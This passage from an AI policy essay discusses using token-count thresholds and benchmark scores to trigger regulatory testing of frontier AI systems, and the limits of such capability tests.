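A regulator could instead use the limit only to decide which systems to test for dangerous abilities. The published arguments for this approach again concern training thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should be only an initial filter, while measured capabilities can determine when developers need further safety measures. Heim and Koessler agree, and add that precautionary measures can apply as soon as a model crosses the compute threshold, provided the company can drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

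Expert opinion is less settled. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked participants about 98 statements. They generally agreed that different types of threshold should serve different purposes but were divided on the role of training compute.

For inference, the duty could apply to a system, meaning a model together with its effort setting and search program. The provider would have to test a system the first time any customer's task on it exceeded 10 million tokens. Later tasks would not require another test unless the system changed. This would remove most of the overlap problem. A provider may handle a billion tasks but offer only a few dozen systems, so a false alarm would lead to one test instead of blocking a customer's work.

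It also makes an outdated limit less harmful. V4 Flash solves a puzzle with 71,000 tokens, but some customer will probably use it for a job that takes more than 10 million tokens. That job would trigger the test, and if the test found a dangerous ability, safeguards could apply to every use of the system, including short ones.

A provider could avoid the test by stopping every job at 9.9 million tokens, so the regulator would need another trigger that does not depend on compute, such as a score on an ordinary benchmark that matches the score of a system already found dangerous. By that standard, V4 Flash would need a test as soon as it matched o3-preview, however few tokens it used. Some of these tests would be unnecessary, since many small models match larger ones on benchmarks without having their broader abilities.

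Much then depends on the quality of the tests. Heim and Koessler warn that testers cannot easily prove that a model lacks an ability, that small changes in a prompt can alter the result and that companies may choose favourable tests. Testers must also decide how much inference compute to allow. A system that fails at a dangerous task with 100,000 tokens may succeed with 10 million, so they would have to try several amounts, including the largest that customers can buy.

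Long jobs on private computers would still not trigger a test, although officials could test published open-weight models themselves. Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms and rates none of them adequate against a technically capable state that runs its own models.
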